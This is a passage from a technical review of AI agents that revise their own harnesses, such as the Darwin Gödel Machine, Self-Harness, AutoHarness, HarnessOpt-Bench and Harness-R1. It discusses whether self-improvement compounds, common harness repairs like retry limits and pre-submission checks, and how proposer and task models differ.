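| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The evolved meta agent alone produced nearly all of the gain. Among other things, it had written code that records every version's score and calculates whether recent versions are improving. It also kept notes on what had worked. In one note, it wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the same test.

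Here too, the starting agent scored zero because of its output format. The test therefore rewards a meta agent for fixing that format, and the large number may overstate how much better it is at later, harder improvements.

### Do the gains compound?

An editor can get better without its gains compounding. Suppose the first round adds 8 points to an agent's score and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before:

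```
total gain = 8 · (1 + r + r² + …) = 8 / (1 − r)     if r < 1
```

With *r* = 0.5, the total approaches 16 points. If self-editing raises *r* to 0.7, the total approaches 27, but the gains still shrink toward zero. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, which requires each round to improve the editor enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the remaining failures.

The main evidence that self-improvement compounds comes from two systems led by Jenny Zhang. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Self-editing seems to have produced a larger share of usable agents as well as a better final score. The hyperagent test goes further, because the meta agent's skill carried over to a job that was new to it. If such skills carry over between projects, each project could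 begin with a better editor than the last.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds while the meta agent kept changing itself. Those that began with agents from earlier runs reached 0.640, and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. They argue that gains are harder to make at higher scores, so even a small lead may matter. But a fixed meta agent had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, about the same score as the self-editing ones reached in 200. Starting with agents from earlier runs seems to have given a head start that the others eventually made up.

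The scores reported by Robeyns and colleagues don't show acceleration either. The best SWE-bench score rose by 5 points in round 3, 16 in round 4, 9 in round 9 and 6 in round 14, so the gains became smaller and less frequent after round 4. Agents solve the easiest tasks first, so gains could slow even if the editor was improving, but *r* was evidently below 1 for most of the run.

The frozen model is one likely reason. Better code can prompt the model for more ideas, test them and store the results, but it can't use an idea that the model never produces or can't turn into working code. STOP gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same starting code, and only GPT-4 improved it. The first few changes also tend to fix obvious gaps, such as a missing tool for small edits, and an agent can fix each gap only once.

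This limit may change when someone puts a newer model into the evolved harness. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred less well and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A system could update the model's weights as well as its own code, but none of these systems did.

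People also set the rules of each search. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or scored results. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Their transfer test compares meta agents from only two stages, before and after the earlier runs. Applying the test to meta agents from many points in one long run would show whether the ability to improve keeps growing or levels off.

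## What the generated code does: retries, tool routing, memory and checks

The searches described so far use different methods but often arrive at similar harness changes. Shah and Kathrotia reviewed systems for programming, web browsing, desktop software and robotics and found five recurring families of mechanisms. These break loops, preserve information between steps, check work before the agent stops, recover from turns in which the model does nothing, and confirm that an action had a visible effect, for example by comparing screenshots from before and after a click.

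Much of this generated code consists of instructions for a model. Self-Harness lets a model edit Python functions, but many of those functions only return instructions, so editing them changes what the model reads. A few edits add program logic that controls when to send an instruction. None of the edits that Zhang and colleagues describe blocks an action outright, though some code from other searches does.

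### Repeated commands and long exploration

When a command fails, a model often sends it again unchanged. The seed harness in Self-Harness already included an instruction not to retry blindly, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made it more specific by requiring the model to change the command's parameters, its target or the whole strategy before trying again. The harness does not compare the two commands, so the model can still ignore the rule or satisfy it with a trivial change. The rule can also do harm when a failure is temporary. If a download fails because the network dropped out for a second, an identical retry is the best response.

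MiniMax M2.5's harness uses a counter instead. Once the run contains 50 tool messages, the harness sends the model a message that it seems to be stuck and should sum up its evidence, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. Because the counter includes every tool message, it also interrupts a long build that is going well. A model that begins repeating a failed command at step 5 gets no help for another 45 steps. The seed harness also has a setting for recent tool errors, which might react sooner, but MiniMax's edit left it off. Shah and Kathrotia report that other searches produced counters for consecutive errors and repeated arguments.

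Some models keep reading files and never start the work. Another Qwen edit allows at most three exploratory steps in a row before the model must change something or reach a conclusion. In a large project, three steps may be too few to find a fault, so the model may edit the wrong file. GLM-5's version sets no fixed limit but tells the model to start building and testing if it has explored without producing the required files.

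One of GLM-5's tasks was to build the graphics program POV-Ray. With the seed harness, it spent much of its budget on long downloads and finished even though its checks kept failing. With the edited harness, it changed its approach after a timeout, examined other sources before downloading more, and repaired a failed test image.

### Missing output files

In many command-line tasks, the verifier checks for a file in a particular place, and an agent that runs out of time while exploring leaves nothing there. MiniMax's edit adds an instruction at the start to identify the required file, write a first version as early as possible and then improve it. In one task, which required counting the tokens in part of a dataset, the model explored the data with the seed harness and stopped without writing an answer. With the edited harness, it found the right part, wrote the count to the answer file and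 read the file back. However, if a run ends before the model improves its early draft, a user could mistake the draft for a finished answer.

Qwen's harness sends a reminder when something goes wrong. This is a simplified paraphrase of the edit:

```
# before
def build_input(history):
    return [INSTRUCTIONS] + history

# after
def build_input(history):
    messages = [INSTRUCTIONS] + history
    if has_tool_error(history):
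        messages.append("A call failed because a file is missing. "
                        "Find out which one and create it now.")
    return messages
```

The extraction task described earlier shows the difference. With the first version, Qwen deleted its script after several failed edits. With the second, a tool error triggered the reminder, and Qwen recreated the script, corrected the way it read the program file, wrote the output and tested the result. The script was still there when the verifier checked for it. The final harness contained three other edits, so these two runs don't prove that the reminder alone made the difference.

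The reminder also seems to fire too often. Judging by the name of its condition, it responds to any tool error, but its text always gives a missing file as the cause. After a timeout or a typo, the model would get the wrong diagnosis and might create an unneeded file. In the extraction task, the errors came from changing an existing file, so the diagnosis was apparently wrong there too. The reminder still helped because it drew attention to the file that the verifier would look for.

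### Lost settings and old output

Many harnesses run each command in a fresh shell, so settings from the previous command are lost. A model may install a program, tell the shell where to find it, and get a "command not found" error on the next step. GLM-5's edit tells the model to put such programs in a system folder or save the setting in a startup file, then check that the program runs. Some shells skip startup files when they run a single command, so a setting saved there may have no effect. On a user's own computer, the setting could outlast the task and change how other programs behave.

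Shah and Kathrotia describe this repair as middleware that captures and restores settings between commands. The edit in the Self-Harness paper is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it. Middleware would restore the settings after every command.

Old tool output causes the opposite problem, because the harness keeps too much of it. In Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment, most runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash with the seed harness used up all 12 turns rereading large files. The generated code keeps only the beginning and end of any output more than two turns old, and adds a line showing the current turn and the edits so far. Accuracy on the 20 development and validation tasks rose fivefold from a low base, and token use fell.

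This kind of compaction can delete the one useful line in a long test log if the error is in the middle. The model then has to run the tests again or guess. Compaction can also raise the price of the remaining text, because a provider can reuse cached input only up to the first change. Some harnesses therefore remove old output in larger blocks and less often.

### Tool descriptions, output and routing

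Each tool description takes up space in every model call, and similar descriptions make it harder to pick the right tool. Shah and Kathrotia list malformed calls and inconsistent tool choices as warning signs. A harness can instead keep the descriptions in a catalogue, search it for tools that fit the task and load only those. Sixty descriptions of 300 tokens each add 18,000 tokens to every call, while five add 1,500. But if the search misses the right tool, the model gets no description of it. These code-writing systems adopt or adjust on-demand loading, which was already an established technique.

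The code from Shah and Kathrotia's experiment also limits how much the tools return. The model sees a large file one section at a time, and the harness shortens long command output before adding it to the history. This leaves room for more steps, but the model may edit a function after seeing only half of it.

Some systems choose between whole harnesses. Shah and Kathrotia describe Mixture of Self-Improving Branches, which develops several specialised harnesses and uses a prompt-based router to choose one for each task. Turbo Harness instead trains a small model to write a patch for each task. If either system chooses badly at the start, the agent may use an unsuitable harness for the whole task. Routing between models carries the same risk, as in the log-file script that sent every file with a single error line to the cheaper model.

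### Stopping without a check

On SWE-bench Verified, all three models in Self-Harness received some form of check before submission. MiniMax can call a subagent that looks for an empty patch, and its instructions are to run the most relevant test. Qwen's subagent reads the patch and runs the failing test itself. If a test can't start because a package is missing, GLM-5's instructions are to install the package and run the test again.

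When fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, GLM-5 with the seed harness checked only the syntax of its patch. The patch failed four tests for the bug and five tests of existing behaviour. With the final harness, the model installed the missing packages, ran the tests and submitted a patch that passed all 72 tests.

The code in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment goes further and lets the agent finish only if the patch is non-empty, the edited Python files compile, and a test run has succeeded since the last edit. This check blocks the correct response when nothing should be changed, for example because the bug report is mistaken. A model can also pass it with a test that has little to do with the bug. If the tests can't run, the agent may use its remaining turns trying to satisfy the check. The generated code makes an exception for the final turn, which is why one run with the stronger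 Gemini 4 Argon ended with an untested edit.

### Empty turns

A reasoning model writes a long internal draft before it acts, and the harness or provider limits the draft's length. If the model reaches the limit before it calls a tool, its reply contains no tool call, and the ten-line loop would treat that reply as the end of the task.

Luo and colleagues found this to be the most common failure of Qwen3.6-27B on four of six benchmarks. HarnessBank's repair switches reasoning off after an empty turn so that the model acts. On LiveCode, a set of programming problems, the evolved harness raised the test score from 58.1% to 71.8%. Neither a token limit 16 times as large nor switching reasoning off for the whole task reproduced the gain. The timing of the repair therefore matters, although the model may then have to take a difficult step without reasoning.

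### Different repairs for different models

The table summarises the edits that Self-Harness kept.

| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | Write the output early; label image content correctly; redirect after 50 tool messages | Check for missing Python modules; limit exploration; don't repeat failed commands; reminder after a tool error | Make settings persist; move from exploring to building and testing |
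| SWE-bench Verified | Look for an empty patch; run the relevant test | Inspect the patch and run the failing test | Install missing packages and rerun the test |
| AppWorld | Read every page; respect time limits; check how the task should end | Read every page; answer only when asked | Read every page; answer only when asked |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the differences as repairs for each model's own weaknesses. This is plausible for Terminal-Bench, where the three lists have little in common. But on AppWorld, all three models received nearly the same rules, which suggests that the benchmark determined those repairs. In one task, MiniMax with the seed harness asked all seven dinner guests to pay their share. With the new rules, it read every page of transactions, found that four had already paid, and asked only the other three. The paper reports only one final harness for each model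 and benchmark, and a second search with the same model might have kept different edits.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence by swapping repairs between models. On AppWorld, Qwen3.6-27B often produced empty turns and benefited from a self-check before finishing. A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, made careless errors and gained 13.6 points from a checklist before submission. When each model was given the other's repair, the gains were only 1.2 and 0.2 points.

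A repair that helps one model can also make another worse. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned too little on competition mathematics, and a setting that made it reason more raised its score by 15.3 points. The larger Qwen model already reasoned too long, and adding the same kind of setting to its evolved harness lowered its score by 15.7 points.

### Code that rejects illegal moves

In a chess competition on the website Kaggle, illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write code to prevent them. For each game, it wrote one function that proposes a legal move and another that decides whether a given move is legal. During play, the harness uses the second function like this:

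```
move = model(board)
while not is_legal(board, move):
    move = model(board, warning="illegal move")
play(move)
```

The model develops both functions before the agent plays:

1. The code plays up to 1,000 steps in ten parallel copies of the game. Play stops when the game rejects a move or the code crashes.
2. The model receives up to five of these failures with their error messages and rewrites the code. If the checker had approved the rejected move, the model revises both functions. If the checker had correctly called it illegal, the model revises only the function that proposed it.
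3. The search keeps many versions in a tree. It picks the next one to revise by a random draw that favours versions with a high share of legal moves.
4. It stops when every move is legal or time runs out.

Lou and colleagues used 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and many variants, and left out nine that require free conversation. Where a game listed the valid moves, they removed the list so that the code could not copy it. Training took 14.5 rounds on average in the 32 games they chose for full matches, and 64 rounds for standard chess. In new test runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

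The next experiments tested complete agents on 16 two-player and 16 one-player games. In the two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. The table gives average rewards in the one-player games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Average reward |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
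| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Generated code alone | 0.870 |

The largest gain from the checker came in a peg-jumping puzzle, where the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98% and the reward rose from 0.325 to 0.782. In Bandit, a game about choosing between uncertain payoffs, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208. Almost all of Flash's moves in Bandit were already legal, so the checker had little to reject, and with 20 matches the drop may be due to chance.

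The paper's abstract claims that the harness prevents all illegal moves, but in the one-player matches the share of legal moves ranged from 96.6% to 100%. One likely reason is that training tested moves proposed by the code, while in a match the language model may try moves that the code never proposed. The checker can also reject a legal move, perhaps the best one available. The training procedure corrects the code only after the game rejects a move, so it has no direct way to detect a checker that is too strict.

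For the last row of the table, the model wrote a complete strategy for each game, and the program played without calling a model. It beat GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) in three games, lost in five and tied in eight. Its average is higher than GPT-5.2's because it had large leads in those three games. The program costs almost nothing to run, whereas the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

### Rules in the prompt and checks in code

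A check in code runs every time its condition is met, whereas a model deciding what to do next may give little weight to a rule in its prompt, since the rule is surrounded by thousands of other tokens. Fu and colleagues point out that code can also keep state. A program can count 50 tool messages exactly, while a model would have to recount them from a history that compaction may have shortened.

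Shah and Kathrotia compared text rules with a generated code check, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. One optimiser could write only text rules, and its first rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested patch. On 20 bugs from a project that the search had not used, the number of runs that stopped without a check rose from three to six, compared with none under the generated code check. The increase may be due to chance, but the six violations show that the model did not always follow the text rule.

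The agent solved 1 of 40 test bugs with the text rules and 16 with the generated code. Enforcement explains only part of this difference, because the code also included compaction and shorter tool output. Most runs with the seed harness had failed because they ran out of turns, which a check on stopping does not fix. On those 20 bugs, the stronger Gemini 4 Argon never stopped without a check with either the seed harness or the text rules. It solved 6 of 40 bugs with the text rules and 4 without them.

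Changing the prompt cannot fix some failures. Luo and colleagues also ran GEPA, the optimiser that changes only prompts, on LiveCode, and in 47 rounds it found nothing better than its starting prompt. GEPA's weaker proposer may have contributed, but a model that has used up its reasoning budget cannot act on an instruction to recover. The harness can still call the model again with different settings.

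Instructions work well when they supply a rule that the model lacks but can follow. Qwen's final AppWorld harness relied on two prompt rules, and its overall pass rate rose from 22.5% to 52.2%. The model could already request further pages, and one rule was to do so before acting. According to research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, prohibitions work better than step-by-step procedures, which make an agent rigid when a task departs from the expected pattern.

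The code also has to be able to evaluate any condition it enforces. It can check that a test passed after the last edit, but it generally can't check that the patch is correct.

### Routine engineering and subject matter

Most of the published edits concern routine engineering. The Terminal-Bench edits in Self-Harness deal with files, missing packages, repeated commands and lost settings, and none explains a task's subject matter. HarnessBank covers a wider range of work and shows the same tendency. On each of five benchmarks, one kind of failure, either an empty turn or finishing without checking the work, accounted for 49% to 88% of failures with the starting harness.

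HarnessBank also allows edits that add knowledge, and has accepted some. In one AppWorld case, however, the proposer tried to add knowledge to fix a failure caused by a limit of the model. The agent failed all 24 attempts at the target task both before and after the edit, and the gate rejected the edit. The AppWorld rules in Self-Harness fall between engineering and subject matter, since they describe how simulated apps present their data and how a task should end.

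The clearest example of reasoning about a subject is the Minesweeper program in AutoHarness, which marks cells that must contain mines and cells that must be safe. It also compares neighbouring clues. Suppose one clue requires one mine among cells A and B, and another requires one mine among A, B and C. The mine must be in A or B, so C is safe. When no cell is certain, the program picks the cell with the lowest estimated risk.

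Games suit this approach because their rules are short and every move produces feedback. Software bugs seldom come with simple rules or such frequent feedback. Even the Minesweeper code relies on a guess, since it assumes that every board has ten mines. On a board with a different number, it would misjudge the risk of cells far from any clue.

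## Which models write good harness code, and which benefit from it

In Xu's experiment, each model revised the harness it was using, and GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna gained little or nothing. They may have written poor edits, or written good ones and failed to make use of them. To find out which, experimenters need to have one model write the harness and another work in it.

### Benchmarks for proposers

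*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents improve other agents. The coding agent receives the task agent's code, a description of the task and a budget of eight full evaluations. The test bed saves every edit as a separate version, deducts each evaluation from the budget and blocks access to the test questions. At the end, it selects the version with the best validation score and runs it on the test set.

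The group ran 105 searches on five benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex as proposers. Three of the benchmarks require tools: GAIA (questions for a general assistant), TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The best proposers raised scores on these three by 8 to 9% on average, but scores hardly changed on GPQA and MATH, which test reasoning in science and mathematics. The two Claude models did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the tool benchmarks, while GPT-5.2-Codex did best on GPQA.

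The proposers nearly always edited the prompt first and tried few different kinds of change, and their improvements often failed to carry over to another task model. Their results also depended heavily on their instructions and tools. A detailed guide with a library of design patterns led to higher peak scores but occasional severe drops, while an instruction to test one change at a time gave smaller, steadier gains. Claude Code improved average performance by 3% when it had only the data and a limited budget for model calls, and by 8% when it also had VeRO's tools for reading traces and returning to earlier versions.

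A later benchmark from the same group holds these conditions more nearly constant. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five newer models the same seed harnesses and evaluation budgets on four tasks. The proposer sees traces from the development tasks but only an average score from the validation tasks, and it cannot reach the test tasks at all. It names one final harness, whose score counts as a share of the possible improvement:

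```
gain = (new test score − seed test score) / (1 − seed test score)
```

The seed for OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, has about 130 lines of code and scores 34.1%, so a gain of 0.63 means a final score of 75.6%. Every proposer worked in OpenCode, and the table gives each one's average over two runs. The last row is a rough estimate of measurement noise, and the group treats differences smaller than that as unresolved.

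| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Noise estimate | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.035 |

Opus 5 came first and Terra last on all four tasks. The order in between is less certain, since Kimi K3's two OfficeQA runs ended at 0.23 and 0.59. The GAIA seed is a stub that doesn't work, so that column measures how well a model builds an agent, while the other three measure how well it improves one.

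The gain also depends on the harness the proposer works in. Switching the proposer model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, and switching its harness changed it by 0.079. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.29 in OpenCode to 0.49 in Codex, but across all models and tasks, the vendors' own harnesses had no consistent advantage.

Newer releases generally did better. Over five GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49, never falling from one release to the next. Over five Claude Opus releases, the gain ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 and sometimes fell between releases.

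The better proposers tried changes to more parts of the harness, such as the step limit, the tool descriptions and the retry rules. They may simply have done more work, because proposers that touched more parts also made more changes overall. Proposers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less, and only 7 of the 111 runs ever requested detailed sections of a trace. In the Meta-Harness experiment, by contrast, raw traces raised median accuracy by 15 points. The results may differ because the Meta-Harness researchers controlled access to the traces, while the HarnessOpt-Bench proposers chose how much to read, and a proposer in difficulty may read more. Those proposers also had a score for every development task, which may have been enough to locate most failures.

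*Doc2Harness* (2026) objects more generally that when a model revises a harness using feedback, a higher task score may come from skilled editing or simply from more search. HarnessOpt-Bench limits the evaluations but not the proposer's reasoning. The recorded token counts support the objection on OfficeQA, where the task model used 3.8 million tokens with Opus 5 as proposer and 1.3 million with Terra. They don't support it on BrowseComp-Plus, where Opus 5 gained three times as much as Sonnet 5 even though the task model used fewer tokens with it (12.5 million compared with 16.1 million). *Doc2Harness* avoids the problem by asking models to build a harness from a specification, whose features a benchmark can check one by one.

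### Building a harness and then improving it

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested both writing and revising a harness in one experiment. They used ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a player finishes levels in few actions compared with people. Each model started from a minimal repository and wrote a complete harness for playing the games. It then revised the harness twice, each time after receiving the source code, traces, scores and costs from five practice games. Lehmann and Vahdati ran every version on twenty other games that played no part in the revisions.

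They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts each. All 27 attempts produced a working harness, but the scores ranged from zero to nearly the maximum. The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse. When they evaluated one unchanged harness ten times, its score had a standard deviation of 4 points, so many of the smaller changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Repeated tests did confirm the direction of one gain of about 31 points and one loss of about 17.

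A model could keep its previous harness if the evidence for a change was weak, but none ever did. Lehmann and Vahdati tried a rule that picks whichever of the three versions had the best practice score. This raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They chose the rule after the experiment, so it needs a fresh test. But the result suggests that models are worse at deciding whether to keep an edit than at writing one, and that a program can make part of that decision for them.

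In this experiment, the model that wrote the harness also played the games, so a model that played poorly may still have written a good harness that another model could have used well.

### Separating the writer from the user

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently varied the model that revises the harness (the proposer) and the model that uses it (the task agent). The agent works through a stream of tasks in batches, and the proposer revises the harness after each batch. To compare proposers, the researchers paired each of seven with the same three task agents (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). To compare task agents, they paired each of six with the same three proposers. The proposers could edit skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories.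 They could not change the tools or the code that controls the loop.

The proposers differed little, by at most 3.1 points on each of the three benchmarks, and their ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3-235B led on SWE-bench Verified with an average gain of 8.2 points but came last on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, with 0.6. On SkillsBench, which tests work with skills in many fields, the smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, led with 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

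In one SkillsBench task, Opus 4.6 left out a filter for one kind of event and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 when given a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6. The two skills described the same steps and differed mainly in detail and length.

HarnessOpt-Bench, by contrast, found that the choice between Opus 5 and Terra as proposer changed the final score on OfficeQA by about 32 points. The VeRO searches also found clear differences between proposers on the tool benchmarks. The most obvious explanation is that the studies involved different kinds of edits. Once a failure is visible in the traces, a small model may well be able to write down the missing step, as in the SkillsBench example. Redesigning a program, testing it and deciding how to use a limited number of tests is harder and leaves more room for models to differ.

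Lin and colleagues' design also makes the differences between proposers look smaller. They score each proposer by averaging over three agents. Two of these, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, gained less than 3 points on SWE-bench with any of the three proposers in the second comparison, so a better proposer could show its advantage only through the third, Qwen3-235B. The averages also include tasks from early in the stream, before the harness had changed much. The SkillsBench percentages are consistent with 86 tasks, which would make Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Opus 4.6 about four tasks out of 258 across the three agents.

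### Which models benefit

The task agents differed much more than the proposers. This table gives each agent's pass rate with the starting harness and its largest gain, in percentage points, with any of the three proposers.

| Task agent | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench | MCP-Atlas |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 (+4.4) | 0.0 (+5.8) | 3.6 (+1.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 (+19.3) | 4.7 (+1.1) | 25.0 (+4.3) |
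| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 (+15.8) | 0.0 (+7.0) | 28.0 (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 (+2.4) | 5.8 (+15.1) | 42.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 (+2.8) | 24.4 (+3.5) | 54.0 (+3.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 (+2.6) | 25.6 (+5.8) | 61.0 (+3.6) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench and weaker on MCP-Atlas. It fits the SkillsBench results poorly, because Haiku 4.5 gained the most, Qwen3-235B gained the least, and the weakest and strongest agents gained the same amount.

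Weak agents often failed to use the skills they had. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its runs, while the three models that loaded skills most often did so in about 96%. In one run, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer action, and the environment did not recognise the request. When it did load a skill, it followed the skill's advice in only 14% of runs, as judged by a language model, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Its adherence, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of a run, while that of Opus 4.6 fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

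A model can load a skill without following it. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them in only 35% of those runs, which may explain why it gained so little on SkillsBench.

Lin and colleagues suggest that strong agents have less to gain because they already solve many tasks. This is plausible for SWE-bench, where Opus 4.6 starts at 74.2%, but it can't fully explain the results on SkillsBench, where three quarters of the tasks were still unsolved. Perhaps a written procedure couldn't fix the failures that remained there.

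Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend money on a better task agent before a better proposer. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 started 36 points ahead of Qwen3-235B, while changing the proposer changed either agent's final score by at most 5.1 points. The advice is sound for edits to skills and prompts, but the HarnessOpt-Bench results suggest that it does not extend to rewriting a simple harness program, where a strong proposer can add tens of points.

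### Training a proposer on the results of its edits

A proposer's weights usually stay fixed, however well or badly its edits turn out. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters specifically to repair harnesses. They call it the engineer. The task agent, a frozen Qwen3.5-9B, worked in three simulated environments: WebShop (buying a product that matches a request), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and DBBench (database queries). Training went as follows:

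1. The task agent attempts a batch of tasks, and a program condenses its failed runs into a short report.
2. The engineer reads the report and writes eight alternative patches. A patch can add code at four hooks: at the start of a task, before the model decides, before an action runs and after its result arrives.
3. The task agent repeats the whole batch with each valid patch in turn.
4. The change in its average score is the reward, and training makes patches with above-average rewards more likely.

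```
reward(P)    = average of (score with patch P − score without it)
advantage(P) = (reward(P) − mean of the 8 rewards) / their standard deviation
```

Suppose the eight rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.139, so the best patch has an advantage of about 2.0 and the worst about −1.6. A patch that fails to run gets a reward of zero, which is higher than the reward for a working patch that makes the agent worse. The batch includes tasks that the agent had already solved, so the engineer's reward also falls if its patch breaks any of them. Repeating only the failed tasks would have credited a patch with every lucky success.

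Before this stage, the engineer learned from about 1,000 GPT-5.5 examples that had not lowered the agent's score. The table shows the task agent's success rates (%) with different editors.

| Editor | ALFWorld | WebShop | DBBench | Average |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.4 | 33.6 | 64.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 47.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 65.3 | 48.8 |
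| Engineer trained on examples only | 39.4 | 38.6 | 61.3 | 46.4 |
| Engineer also trained on rewards | 53.2 | 42.2 | 65.3 | 53.6 |

Most of the trained engineer's improvement came from the rewards rather than from imitating GPT-5.5. The six large models that Shao and colleagues tried as editors all ended between 44.3% and 48.8%, a range about as narrow as that of the proposers in the study by Lin and colleagues. These editors had to write a patch from one reading of the report, without testing it. Proposers in HarnessOpt-Bench can test their ideas, which may be another reason models differ more there. The trained engineer could not test its patches either, but it had practised on other tasks from the same three environments.

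The main experiment's score included the tasks whose failures the engineer had repaired, so Shao and colleagues also ran a stricter test. The editor saw ten failures per environment and wrote one patch for each, and the agent tried the patches on the 1,270 remaining tasks. The trained engineer's patches raised success by an average of 8.9 points over three repetitions. Patches by Qwen3.5-397B lowered it by 4.3 points, and those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro made little difference. The trained engineer had evidently learned to write repairs that work beyond the failures it sees, at least within these environments.

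Without further training, the engineer also wrote new patches for twenty other task agents. All twenty improved, by an average of 7.06 points. Agents with about a billion parameters gained little. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1B model gained 1.2 points, the 4B 12.0, the 12B 10.4 and the 27B 9.3. Among the Llama models, the 1B gained 2.2 points, the 3B 7.0 and the 8B 10.5. The Qwen3 models did not show this pattern.

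These results give some support to the idea that mid-level models benefit most, and extend it from written skills to code. A hook runs whether or not the model decides to load it, so forgetting to use the harness can't be the only problem for very small models. A hook that blocks a bad action helps only if the model can then produce a better one.

Two other systems train the editor while the task model stays fixed. *Evo²* (2026) trains one model for two roles in a tree search over harnesses. The proposer modifies a harness, and the reflector reads the results and recommends keeping the new version, revising it or borrowing a strategy from another branch. The model is trained on the outcomes and then continues the search.

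*Turbo Harness* (2026) trains an editor to write a separate patch to a general harness for every task. Training samples several patches for each task and rewards those that help the frozen model do better. The trained editor then reads a new task and a collection of advice, and writes one patch before the agent begins. If the patch can't be applied, the agent uses the general harness. This approach suits collections of varied tasks, where a rule that helps with one task may hinder another. But the patch for a new task isn't tested before the agent uses it, whereas Harness-R1 can test a patch by repeating a batch.

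### Changing the weights and the harness together

A single model can also learn both to do the tasks and to write the harness. DeepReinforce advertises Ornith 1.0 as doing this. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, or HASE (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B learns both through the same process. HASE and HarnessBank come from different groups.

During training, the model can submit an answer at once or first edit parts of its harness, such as the prompt or the code that retrieves earlier examples. If it makes an edit, it must then submit an answer using the edited harness, and the reward depends only on the quality of that answer. The edit is then discarded unless it led to a better answer than the current harness did. At the end of each phase, a program tests the most promising edits on validation tasks and makes the best one permanent.

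In one training case, a patient reported high fever, weakness and muscle pain. The harness retrieved cases of pneumonia and other unrelated illnesses, and the model wrongly answered pneumonia. It then rewrote the retrieval code to rank cases by shared symptoms, received examples of dengue and typhoid, and correctly answered dengue.

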